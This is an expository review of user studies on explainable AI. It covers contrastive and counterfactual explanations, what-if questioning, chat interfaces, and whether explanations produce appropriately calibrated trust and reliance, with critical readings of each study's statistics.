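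According to notes on *Evaluating XAI*, neither rules nor examples taught participants to predict the advice, but the rules did help them identify which factor had decided it. That isn't surprising, since a contrastive rule states the deciding factor. To predict new advice, people also need to know when other factors take over, which a contrastive answer leaves out. The experiment can't show whether naming the alternative helped, though, because both kinds of explanation were contrastive.

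Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, worked with agents that learn by trial and error. Their explanations describe what would have followed if the agent had acted differently, so they give the consequences of the alternative as well as naming it. Winikoff reports that their evaluation, like his own, found that the explanations people preferred were not consistently the more effective ones. If preference and effectiveness don't consistently match in two quite different settings, a preference survey can't establish that naming the alternative helps.

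### Explanations that anticipate the user's choice

The best evidence that a foil can help people learn comes from Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They argue that ordinary explanations only justify the system's recommendation and leave out what the user was thinking. Many programs that use a foil choose whichever alternative is closest in the model, which may not be one a person would have chosen. The drone's answer about charging had this problem.

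Buçinca and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict people's choices, using choices that laypeople had made without help. Their participants read about a fictional person and chose the best of seven exercises for that person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The system recommends pilates, while the separate model predicts that many people would pick resistance training. According to the explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

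To find these reasons, the program scores both exercises on how well their intensity, benefits and setting suit Natalie. It weights each aspect by its importance, which it learned from an expert's choices, and then subtracts:

difference = weighted score of the recommended exercise − weighted score of the foil

In an invented example, pilates scores 1 for muscle, 3 for flexibility and 1 for being indoors, while resistance training scores 2, 0 and 1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives −1, +3 and 0. The +3 for flexibility is a reason to choose pilates, the −1 for muscle is a point in favour of resistance training, and the 0 is left out because both exercises take place indoors. GPT-4, a language model, then turns the result into sentences and adds background knowledge, such as how pilates improves flexibility.

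The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. Everyone solved five problems alone, then 14 with or without the system's help, and finally another five alone, which showed how much they had learned.

| Help during the 14 problems | Correct afterwards, adjusted for earlier score |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with a one-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrastive explanation with a random foil | 41% |
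| Contrastive explanation with the participant's own choice as the foil | 43% |
| Contrastive explanation with a predicted foil | 47% |

People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = .02). The effect was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was eight percentage points, which is less than half a question on a five-question test. Still, it came from about a dozen short explanations, and people who saw one-sided explanations did not learn significantly more than those who got no help.

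The comparison with the group without help is less reliable than the comparisons among the four groups with AI help. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% while using the system or who chose the same exercise more than half the time. They applied this rule only to those four groups, which may have made them look better.

A good foil seemed to help more than a random one, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .09). Even a random foil was worth considering, because any of the seven exercises would do Natalie some good. Random foils would probably be much worse in medicine, where most treatments have nothing to do with a given patient's illness.

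It is harder to explain why the group whose own choices served as foils did not learn significantly more than the group with one-sided explanations. These participants chose an exercise first, and the system then explained why its recommendation was better, so it did not have to guess the foil. One possible reason is that they received a one-sided explanation whenever their choice matched the recommendation. They also reported feeling less competent and less free in their decisions than people who saw predicted foils. People may learn more easily from a mistake that "many people" would make than from their own.

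The contrastive explanations did not improve decisions while people were using the system. Participants who saw predicted foils got 56% of those problems right, compared with 58% for those who saw one-sided explanations, and both groups accepted wrong recommendations equally often. The design gave the foils little chance to help, because whenever the recommendation was wrong, the foil was also wrong and usually worse, which made the recommendation look good by comparison. The study would have better tested whether naming an alternative helps people notice mistakes if the foil had sometimes been the correct answer.

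Participants in this experiment learned to choose exercises better, whereas those in the 2009 experiment learned to predict a system's output. Someone could learn that pilates improves flexibility without learning how the program weighs flexibility against muscle. How much participants learned also didn't correlate with how competent they felt, which is another reason not to rely on Winikoff's ratings of understanding.

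The benefit varied from person to person. With predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. The experiment had only one session, so it can't show how long the improvement would last.

### Who should supply the foil?

Winikoff recommends that users name the foil themselves, as in "why did you do X instead of Y?" This keeps the system from guessing the wrong alternative, but people seldom name one without prompting, as the questions for household robots showed. Requiring a foil would make a short question more work to ask.

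People who had to choose an exercise before seeing any advice had a poor experience, but that isn't a strong argument against asking users to name an alternative. Those people had to choose whether or not they had an opinion. A user who asks why the drone isn't helping the rescuer already has an alternative in mind and can state it in a few words.

If the user doesn't name an alternative, the system can try to predict one. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, built a home automation plugin that does this. When a resident asks for an explanation, the plugin uses the situation to select the rule she most likely expected to apply. If the blinds close on a sunny afternoon, she may have expected the rule that opens them in daylight. Herbold and colleagues showed that the method can work in four test scenarios, but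 they didn't measure how often it would correctly guess what residents expected.

It is easier to predict what people would choose when there is a record of their usual choices, as there was for the exercises, or an accepted standard. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a medical system could use the treatment recommended by clinical guidelines as the predicted choice, and they cite research in which clinicians said they would like such comparisons. A doctor who follows the guidelines would then learn why this patient is an exception. But a single prediction won't fit everyone, since the people who supplied the exercise choices disagreed a good deal.

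A wrong guess about which alternative the user has in mind does less harm if the user can see it. The answer about the spatula didn't name its alternative, so readers could only tell that something was missing. The explanation in the exercise study did name it, so a reader who had been thinking of swimming could see that the explanation was about resistance training. The system also needs to let users correct the guess, because people preferred the full answer even when the drone named the alternative.

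Naming an alternative is most likely to help when the system had several reasonable options and the user expected a particular one, especially if she wants to judge a mistake or learn to make such decisions herself. She should name the alternative if she has already thought of it. If she doesn't name one, the system can guess which one she expected and show her its guess. For example, Maria's phone could guess that she wanted it to vibrate, explain why it didn't, and let her choose another comparison, such as why her manager's message got through. If she has no alternative in mind, the phone should give her the main reasons without inventing one.

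## When do "what if" and "how to" answers help?

Someone whose loan application is rejected may care less about the reasons than about what would get it approved. She can ask what-if questions by changing the figures on her application and seeing whether the output changes. Or she can ask a how-to question, and the system will give a counterfactual explanation, such as "with £2,000 more income, the loan would have been approved".

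### One refused loan

Suppose a lender's program approves a loan if the applicant has held her job for at least 12 months and her income minus twice her debt is at least £24,000. Maria, who can't see this rule, earns £30,000, owes £4,000 and has had her job for 14 months. Her income minus twice her debt is £22,000, so the program refuses her.

To answer "how can I get the loan?", the program searches for the smallest change that would reverse its decision. Either £2,000 more income or £1,000 less debt would get Maria the loan, but the program shows her only the smaller change, which depends on how the designer measures size. The debt change is smaller in pounds, while the income change is smaller as a percentage (7%, compared with 25% for the debt).

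If she gets the answer about income, she has an exact target, but she doesn't learn that she could repay some debt instead or that her time in the job matters. The answer also holds only if everything else stays the same. If she moves to a better-paid job to earn the extra £2,000, the program will refuse her again because she has only just started there.

She could have discovered this by trying different inputs.

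| What Maria tries | Income | Debt | Months in job | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her real application | £30,000 | £4,000 | 14 | Refused |
| A small raise | £31,000 | £4,000 | 14 | Refused |
| A larger raise | £32,000 | £4,000 | 14 | Approved |
| Paying off some debt | £30,000 | £3,000 | 14 | Approved |
| A better-paid new job | £32,000 | £4,000 | 0 | Refused |

These tries show her two ways to get the loan and one way to lose it, but not the rule. She can't tell, for instance, that a pound of debt counts twice as much as a pound of income, because for all she knows £500 less debt would also have been enough.

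"What if" and "how to" answers describe how inputs affect the program's output, not how they affect the world. For example, a health model might use the number of clinic visits to predict illness. It would then predict a lower risk if a patient skipped her appointments, but skipping them would be terrible advice.

### Choosing what to try

How much people learn from what-if questions depends on the inputs they choose. If Maria knows that the program refuses her at £30,000 and would approve her at £46,000, she can try the midpoint, £38,000, and keep halving the range. After four tries, she will know that the boundary lies between £31,000 and £32,000. She would learn nothing new by trying £60,000. The boundary she finds applies only to someone with her debt and enough time in the job.

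To choose well, users also have to try to prove themselves wrong. In their 2019 paper on explanation goals, Lim and colleagues compare users to scientists, who form a hypothesis, deduce what it predicts and look for observations that would refute it. Suppose Maria thinks only income matters. Trying higher and higher incomes won't test that idea, because it already predicts approval at some point. She has to keep her income the same and change something else.

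Users who ask what-if questions without looking for an input that changes the system's decision are just collecting more examples, which may have been the problem with the what-if answers in the 2009 decision-tree experiment. A counterfactual explanation spares users this search because the program finds such an input for them.

An interactive page often shows more of the model than a static one, which makes it easy to confuse the benefit of trying inputs with the benefit of seeing more. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues had 199 people use different interfaces to understand a university admissions algorithm. The interfaces differed in whether people could interact with them and whether they showed the algorithm's inner workings. Comparing an interactive page with a static one can isolate the effect of interaction only if both show the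 same amount about those workings.

### What people learned from counterfactuals

Researchers have proposed more than 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations, but a review of almost 120 papers on them found that fewer than a fifth included a test with users. Celar and Byrne (2023) report both figures, along with four experiments of their own, in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*.

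Participants first saw 16 cases from an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Each case gave the person's weight, gender, number of drinks, drinking time and whether they had eaten, followed by the app's decision and an explanation. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Others read causal ones, for example that Zoe was under the limit because she drank little. Two other groups saw the same cases presented as judgements about whether chemicals were safe to handle, with technical labels few people would know. Everyone rated how helpful each explanation was and then saw 16 new cases without decisions or explanations.

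| Participants | The app's decisions | Test on the new cases | Tested result | Rated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | Correct | Predict the app's decision | No difference | Counterfactual higher |
| 173 | Correct | Say whether they would drive or handle the chemical | Counterfactual better | Counterfactual higher, but not significantly (p = .068) |
| 184 | All wrong | Predict the app's decision | No difference | No difference |
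| 186 | All wrong | Say whether they would drive or handle the chemical | No difference | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, people found counterfactuals more helpful but predicted the app's decisions no more accurately with them. Warren and colleagues had earlier tested a similar app and found that people were more satisfied with counterfactuals but no more accurate. Scores in the first experiment were low overall, at 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, when guessing would give 50%. The explanations may have been too vague for the test. Celar and Byrne chose cases close to the limit, where the exact amounts matter, but an explanation that Zoe would have been over the limit with "more" alcohol doesn't include how much more. The experiments also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether people learned anything from either kind.

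The second experiment is the one that favours counterfactuals, and Celar and Byrne suggest that such explanations are most useful when people make decisions of their own. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the app's, so driving was right if the app would have put the participant under the limit and wrong if it would have put her over. People who had read counterfactuals were about 15 percentage points more accurate on the safe cases but about 8 points less accurate on the unsafe ones. They were readier to drive or handle the chemical whether or not it was safe, so their overall gain in accuracy was only three or four points.

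Celar and Byrne interpret the pattern differently. They think an explanation has more force when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual does this when the real outcome was good ("would have been over the limit"), and a causal explanation does it when the real outcome was bad ("was over the limit"). This is possible, but a general shift towards saying yes would produce much the same figures.

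The experiments with wrong decisions show that people may learn little from either kind of explanation. The app reversed every decision, so that drinking less put people over the limit. Participants then correctly predicted its decisions in only 42% of the alcohol cases, worse than guessing. They had evidently predicted what a working app would do, despite having just seen 16 examples of a broken one. With chemicals, where they had no prior knowledge to rely on, they scored 52%.

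### Why the best answer depends on the task

The exact answer Maria got, that she needs £2,000 more income, is nearly ideal if she wants this loan and can get a raise, but it is a poor guide to other people's applications. Her brother earns £40,000 and owes £9,000. Going by her answer, she would expect the program to approve him, but it would refuse him because 40,000 − (2 × 9,000) is also 22,000. To predict his result, she needs to know how debt counts, and trying a few large debts would teach her more about that than getting more answers about her own income.

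Learning the whole rule is harder still. She would have to change one input at a time, then several together, and notice that the job requirement works differently from the other two inputs, because no income is high enough to make up for failing it. If the lender can print the rule, reading it would be much quicker.

Lim and colleagues make a similar distinction. They recommend why-not and how-to answers for someone who wants to find the cause of an outcome, because these narrow the possible causes to a few. For someone who wants to generalise, they recommend showing how cases resemble and differ from one another, how probable the outcomes are, and where the boundaries between them lie. They based this proposal on theories of reasoning and did not test it in that paper.

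The same goes for feature-based explanations, which rank the inputs by how much each contributed to an output. Maria could learn from a ranking that her debt counted heavily against her, but not how much to repay. "Repay £1,000" gives her the amount without showing whether debt is usually important. Which explanation helps more on a test therefore depends on whether the question is about the most important input, which the ranking gives, or about what would reverse the decision, which the counterfactual gives. This may partly explain the mixed results in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, the survey of user studies.

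A prediction test is an unfair way to judge how-to answers, because they are mainly meant to help people change a result. A fairer test would give participants a refused application, let them choose a change they could realistically make, and check whether the model then approved the application. Celar and Byrne's second experiment came closer to this than their first, but participants still only had to choose whether to act, not work out which input to change.

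### Asking in conversation

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that most explanation interfaces are still static, but that simulating other inputs is one of the most common features of the interactive ones. A chat seems a natural way to offer what-if and how-to answers, since users can type questions as they occur to them and ask follow-ups.

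He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested what-if and how-to answers alongside other explanations with 306 people who judged ten loan applications, each listing 11 features. Participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then decided again after seeing the prediction of a model that was right about seven of the ten. One group got no explanations, one opened them from tabs on a dashboard, and three got them through a chat. The four groups with explanations could use a what-if tool, ask for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, see a ranking of the features, see how one feature affected predictions in general, or follow the model's decision path.

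| Interface | Average time | Engagement score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 22 minutes | 3.15 |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 3.33 |
| Chat with set options | 52 minutes | 3.20 |
| Chat with set options, related to the user's own criteria | 45 minutes | 3.28 |
| Chat with a language model (GPT-4) | 62 minutes | 3.44 |

He and colleagues write in their abstract that the chat improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but their test found no significant difference in how well people said they understood the model. On the objective measure of understanding, people who talked to the language model did significantly worse than those who used the dashboard or either of the other chats. They also scored highest on engagement, but the differences weren't significant. Free questioning nearly doubled the time people spent compared with the dashboard, with no reliable gain in understanding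 or engagement, and it increased overreliance on the model.

The objective measure was narrow. He and colleagues asked participants to name the three features that had most influenced their own decision, then compared these with the features that mattered most to the model. Someone who understood that the model relied on an applicant's credit history, but thought this was a mistake and ignored it, would have scored badly. Participants didn't have to predict the model's output for a new applicant or find a change that would get a loan approved, the tasks that what-if and how-to answers suit best. Because participants could open any of the explanations, the results also can't show whether they learned more from the counterfactuals than from the ranking of features.

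Even so, He and colleagues found that participants whose features matched the model's, the objective measure, made more correct decisions (a correlation of .33). Participants' ratings of their own understanding of the features had almost no relation to how often they were right (.05).

The questions in this study were only partly the participants' own. In the first two chats, people picked from set options. In the language model chat they could type anything, but the screen suggested five questions, and around 40% of the 1,946 messages were based on those. Other messages were greetings or requests for an opinion, such as whether the assistant thought the applicant creditworthy. Everyone who got explanations through a chat had to view at least two kinds per application before moving on. Few people who used the language model asked for more than three, which leaves little room for the systematic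 testing that would reveal a rule.

A chat system can also fail by misunderstanding the question. TalkToModel, an earlier system that lets people question a prediction model, has a version for diabetes. When a user asked what the model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, the system answered correctly. When the user then asked "What if it was 105?", the system left the glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105, and predicted diabetes. The user could easily have concluded that a glucose level of 105 was dangerous.

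*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to replace the part of TalkToModel that interprets questions and writes replies. The language model chooses from a list of functions, such as one that computes a prediction for changed inputs, and puts the result into words. The prediction model and the explanation methods stayed the same. Thirty laypeople used both versions to answer multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Of the questions they didn't mark as unanswerable, they got 92.1% right with the new version and 59.0% with the old one. They also needed less time with the new version (5.8 minutes compared with 7.4), and 80% preferred it.

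These are large differences, but they mostly show that the new chat is better at finding answers. Nguyen and colleagues assigned the questions, which included what a feature's highest value in the data was and what the model would predict if a feature rose to a given value. Participants could consult the chat while they answered. With the new version they sent about ten messages to answer nine questions, so they can't have explored much beyond the assigned questions. Unlike participants in the 2009 experiment, they weren't tested after the help was removed. There was also no group that worked without a chat. Nguyen and colleagues cite the loan study as evidence that conversation improves understanding of a model, but the loan study's results don't support that claim.

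Still, people can't learn from a what-if answer to a question they didn't ask, so it helps when the system interprets their questions more accurately. In separate tests, more than 91% of the new system's replies were faithful to what the functions had returned. But if an explanation method misrepresents the prediction model, the system's fluent replies will contain the same mistake.

Neither study can show whether choosing their own questions helps people. To find out, researchers could pair each person who questions a model freely with someone who reads the same questions and answers in the same order, then test how well both predict new cases without the chat. If the questioners did better, choosing the questions would have helped them. If both groups did equally well, a designer could collect the most informative questions from a few skilled users and show everyone else the answers in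 far less than an hour.

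## Do the answers produce trust that the system deserves?

In He and colleagues' loan study, letting people freely question a language model increased their overreliance on the prediction model, meaning they followed it more often when it was wrong. Researchers can miss a result like this if they ask only how much people trust a system.

Higher trust is a good result only if the system deserves it. Suppose one mushroom-identification app is right 98% of the time and another 60%, and the same style of explanation makes people trust both more. The added trust helps users of the first app but endangers users of the second. "Why" answers raised trust in the 2009 decision-tree experiment, and Winikoff's contrastive answers produced higher trust than full ones, but neither result shows whether people would follow good outputs and reject bad ones.

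People can also rely on something they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts her bank's adviser but decides that following his advice is still her best option. She could also trust him in general but think he is wrong this time. To find out whether people rely on a system appropriately, researchers have to watch what they do with right and wrong advice.

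### Counting good and bad changes of mind

Schemmer and colleagues ask people to answer a question alone, show them the system's advice and let them answer again. They need the first answer because a person may have reached the correct final answer without the advice. If Maria has already decided that a mushroom is poisonous and the app agrees, she would have left it alone anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the system's advice. If the question has only two possible answers, either the person's first answer or the system's advice must be right.

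They then calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = correct advice adopted after a wrong first answer / all correct advice received after a wrong first answer

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept against wrong advice / all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both. In the invented example below, a user disagrees with a system 60 times. The system is right 40 times and the user 20.

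| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 30 of 40 (75%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Correct first answers kept | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Correct final answers | 38 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| Switches to the system's answer | 42 of 60 | 49 of 60 |

With explanations, this user switches seven more times than before, four times to a right answer and three times to a wrong one. She gains one correct answer overall, so a study that measured only final accuracy would show a small benefit. But she has also become much worse at resisting the system's mistakes. Without explanations, she adopted 75% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice. With them, she adopts 85% and 75%, so she distinguishes less between correct and wrong advice, with the gap down from 15 percentage points to 10.

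The extra correct answer also depends on how often the system is right when the two disagree. Explanations raise her adoption of correct advice by 10 points and lower her resistance to wrong advice by 15, so she gets more answers right overall only if the system is right more than one and a half times as often as she is in those cases. If each were right in 30 of the 60 cases, she would gain three correct answers and lose four or five. The balance also changes if some mistakes are worse than others. A doctor might accept missing a few good suggestions if it meant she abandoned fewer correct diagnoses.

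Explanations raise this user's score from 38 to 39 because she accepts more of the system's suggestions, including wrong ones. If she accepted all of them, she would score 40. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard and call reliance appropriate only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone. To beat the system, the correct answers she keeps must outnumber the correct suggestions she rejects. Without explanations she keeps eight correct answers and rejects ten correct suggestions, and with explanations she keeps five and rejects six, so she falls short both times.

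*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, places these ratios in one of three main approaches to measuring appropriate reliance. It finds little research on how valid the approaches are across fields.

### Real and fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues applied the ratios in an experiment in which 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer and then received a program's advice. Half of them also saw highlights, produced with LIME, on the words that had influenced the program most. The program was generally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews on which it was right half the time so that participants would see plenty of wrong advice.

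| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Correct first answers kept | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Change in accuracy after advice | −1.6 points | +2.5 points |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlights increased the adoption of correct advice (p = .05) without significantly reducing resistance to wrong advice (p = .54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people were not simply following the program more often, because that would also have made them give up significantly more correct answers. Groups of about 100 people are too small to support that conclusion. The data are also compatible with a fall of around ten points in the correct answers people kept, which would have cancelled out the gain.

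Comparing the two ratios also makes the group that received only advice look less discerning. These participants kept 71.9% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But they also kept about 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was correct, so they mostly kept their answers whether or not the advice was right. The participants who saw highlights kept 69.5% of their correct answers and 61% of their wrong ones, so they distinguished slightly between correct and wrong advice, although a difference of that size is also uncertain.

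The task gave people little useful information. They judged only about 55% of the reviews correctly by themselves, when guessing would give 50%. Schemmer and colleagues also note that answering alone first can anchor people to their initial answer, which may partly explain why they followed so little of the good advice.

The highlights did not change how much participants trusted the program. Participants who trusted it more adopted more of its correct advice, but they also kept fewer of their own correct answers when it was wrong. They were more willing to follow the program but no better at judging when to do so.

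### When an answer reveals doubt

An explanation can lower trust for a good reason. In Lim and Dey's 2011 study, explanations worsened people's impressions of applications that behaved appropriately but showed low certainty. Whether this is bad for users depends on how much trust the application deserved.

Suppose Maria is in a meeting, and her phone estimates a 55% chance that she is in one and silences itself. Without an explanation, she sees the phone do the right thing and assumes that it detected the meeting with high confidence. An explanation that includes the estimate shows her that the action was close to a guess, so she trusts the phone less. If the phone is right in only 55 of every 100 such cases, her lower trust is justified, and she may start checking for missed calls. If it is right in 90 of them, the estimate has misled her into distrusting a phone that works well.

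To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to compare the certainty an application shows with how often it is right, and then check whether people rely on it accordingly. Lim and Dey instead measured understanding and impressions. Their result is still a warning to designers, because a company that tests only what people think of its product will be tempted to hide low certainty from the users who most need to know about it.

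### Trust in a symptom checker

A symptom checker is an app that asks about your symptoms and suggests a cause. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps*, point out that the app's explanations are meant to win enough trust that people will follow its instructions and so take pressure off health services, whereas users want to know what is causing their symptoms.

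The researchers showed 750 healthy people in Britain a video, about three minutes long, in which a chatbot diagnosed head pain. The diagnosis was either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer disease. Participants saw one of three explanations or none. For temporal arteritis, the explanations were:

- The patient has severe pain at the temples, and her scalp and jaw are painful.
- The chatbot had 8,217 earlier cases of people with the same symptoms and this diagnosis.
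- Without the pain in her scalp and jaw, the chatbot would have suggested migraine.

Woodcock and colleagues expected people to prefer the counterfactual explanation, which they call a "why" explanation. They call the other two "how" explanations, but a list of symptoms introduced by "I think this because" also answers a why question in the ordinary sense. The counterfactual differs mainly because it names another diagnosis.

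The kind of explanation had no significant effect on trust for migraine (P = .65) or temporal arteritis (P = .09). Woodcock and colleagues write in their abstract that different explanations produce "significantly different levels of trust" when people need information more, but a P value of .09 does not support this. Separate tests for temporal arteritis also found no significant effect on people's faith in the explanation or their comprehension of it. The experiment could have missed a small difference, though. The researchers had aimed for 200 people per explanation, and dividing them between two diseases left fewer than 100 for each combination of explanation and disease.

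Trust depended more on the disease than on the explanation. It differed significantly between migraine and temporal arteritis among people who saw the list of symptoms (P = .001), the number of earlier patients (P = .049) or no explanation (P = .006). The difference was not quite significant among those who saw the counterfactual (P = .053).

People who saw the list of symptoms had more faith in the chatbot, on average, when the diagnosis was the unfamiliar disease, even though they understood that diagnosis less. Most people have some idea whether nausea fits a migraine, but few know whether a painful jaw fits temporal arteritis, so they may have accepted a reason they couldn't judge. People who saw no explanation also understood the unfamiliar diagnosis less, but they had slightly less faith in the chatbot when it gave that diagnosis. The averages are too close to support a firm conclusion,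 but when faith rises as understanding falls, the increase gives little reason to think the system deserves that trust.

The experiment can't show whether the trust was deserved, because a doctor had checked the material and the chatbot never made a mistake. None of the participants watching was ill or had to act on the advice, and they only reported whether they would follow it.

### Explanations with no content

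The explanation about earlier patients used the same number, 8,217, for a common disease and a rare one. Woodcock and colleagues chose a large number because people in pilot interviews thought lower numbers meant less advanced AI. A patient can't use this explanation to check whether the diagnosis fits her, even though it sounds like evidence.

Eiband and colleagues examined the extreme case, an explanation with no content. For example, a recipe app might suggest lentil soup "because our algorithm selected it for you". This is phrased as a reason but tells the user only that the app made the suggestion, which she already knew. If people trust the app more after reading it, they are responding to the word "because" and not to any information about how the app chose the recipe. Schemmer and colleagues also mention that people sometimes take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of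 competence.

To separate the effect of an explanation's information from the effect of being offered a reason, researchers need to compare trust in three groups: one given real explanations, one given empty ones and one given none. The difference between the first two groups measures what the information adds. Neither the 2009 decision-tree experiment nor Winikoff's included empty explanations, so some of the trust they measured may have come from the mere presence of a reason. This problem is less likely to affect the scores on the 2009 prediction test, because participants couldn't learn a rule from an explanation that didn't contain it.

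### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied whether a person and a system working together could outperform either alone. According to Schemmer and colleagues' summary of the results, showing people which inputs had influenced the system made their reliance on it less appropriate, although Bansal and colleagues had expected people to reject advice when the explanation made no sense. Explanations that adapted to the system's confidence made reliance more appropriate.

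Other studies have conflicting results. Schemmer and colleagues list five that tested explanations of which inputs mattered in a particular case. These explanations made reliance less appropriate in two studies and more appropriate in two, and made no difference in one. The studies measured reliance differently, which may account for some of the conflict.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) emphasise the effort of checking an answer. On this account, people who accept a mistake may have reasonably decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, so an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy.

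A simple rule shows how this could be reconciled with Bansal and colleagues' result. It pays to check an answer when:

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose an assistant picks Maria a train ticket, and a wrong choice would cost her £20. She thinks it gets one ticket in ten wrong, so she stands to lose £2 on average. Looking up the fares herself would take trouble she values at £3, so she accepts the ticket. If the assistant lists the fares beside its choice, checking takes only 50p worth of trouble, so she checks.

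But the list may also look so thorough that she now thinks the assistant is wrong only one time in 50. Her expected loss from not checking falls to 40p, so she no longer checks, even though checking now costs only 50p. The explanation has made checking cheaper but also made it seem less necessary. Whether she catches more mistakes depends on which effect is larger.

This would explain why some explanations help and others don't. Highlighted words in a hotel review may make the advice look well founded, but they barely make it easier to check, because a reader can't verify that the word "luxury" makes a review fake. By contrast, anyone can see whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall. Checking also helps only if the explanation contains the mistake. If the assistant had listed the fares for the wrong day, Maria could compare them in seconds and still buy the wrong ticket.

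The rule is an idealisation, since people don't calculate like this and a check doesn't always reveal an error, but researchers can test it. They could give people the same wrong answers with explanations that look equally professional but differ in how easy they are to verify. They could then keep the ease of verification the same and vary how professional the explanations look. In both cases, they would need to ask people how likely they thought a mistake was and record whether they caught it.

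### Explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, but even a convincing explanation may not be faithful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call the details that support an answer explanations, but stress that these details argue for the answer and may not describe how the model arrived at it.

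In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and arithmetic questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted the wrong answer in nine. Their average confidence in those nine cases was 6.15 out of 7, a little higher than when they accepted correct answers.

The participants then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for sources or asking why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The study is too small to show much about accuracy, but it gives no reason to think users can correct a chat assistant just by questioning it further.

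In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The last column below is the average of people's accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on those it got wrong.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct overall |
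|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

As in the worked example, explanations alone made people slightly more accurate overall but also led them to accept more wrong answers. Sources alone led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched people's intuitions. Participants gave no answer of their own before they saw Theta's, so some who agreed with a mistake would have made it anyway, which limits what we can learn about reliance from these figures. Without those initial answers, we also can't calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios.

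People couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. When no sources were given, they rated the justifications for right answers at 5.52 out of 7 and those for wrong answers at 5.51. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, 65.3% wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation. An unprompted "why" answer can therefore discourage questions that might have exposed the mistake.

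Kim and colleagues produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used a similar method, with prompts that told ChatGPT a review was genuine or deceptive and asked it to explain why in under 50 words. A good case for an answer is little evidence that the answer is right if the model can make a good case for either one.

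### What it takes to notice an error

The results for sources fit the idea that people weigh the time and effort of checking. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people did open one, they spent about 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't. On questions that Theta answered incorrectly, they gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time when they opened a source and 24.2% of the time when they didn't.

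Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links. The sources in this experiment were also mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues note that real assistants often cite pages that don't support their answers. Some participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so for them an unopened link worked much like an explanation with no content.

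An explanation that contradicts itself is easier to check, because the reader doesn't need to look anywhere else. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers had this flaw. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

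The researchers found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text rather than adding them, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions in which they occurred. Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, about seven in ten people still accepted an answer that they could have refuted by checking the paragraph in front of them.

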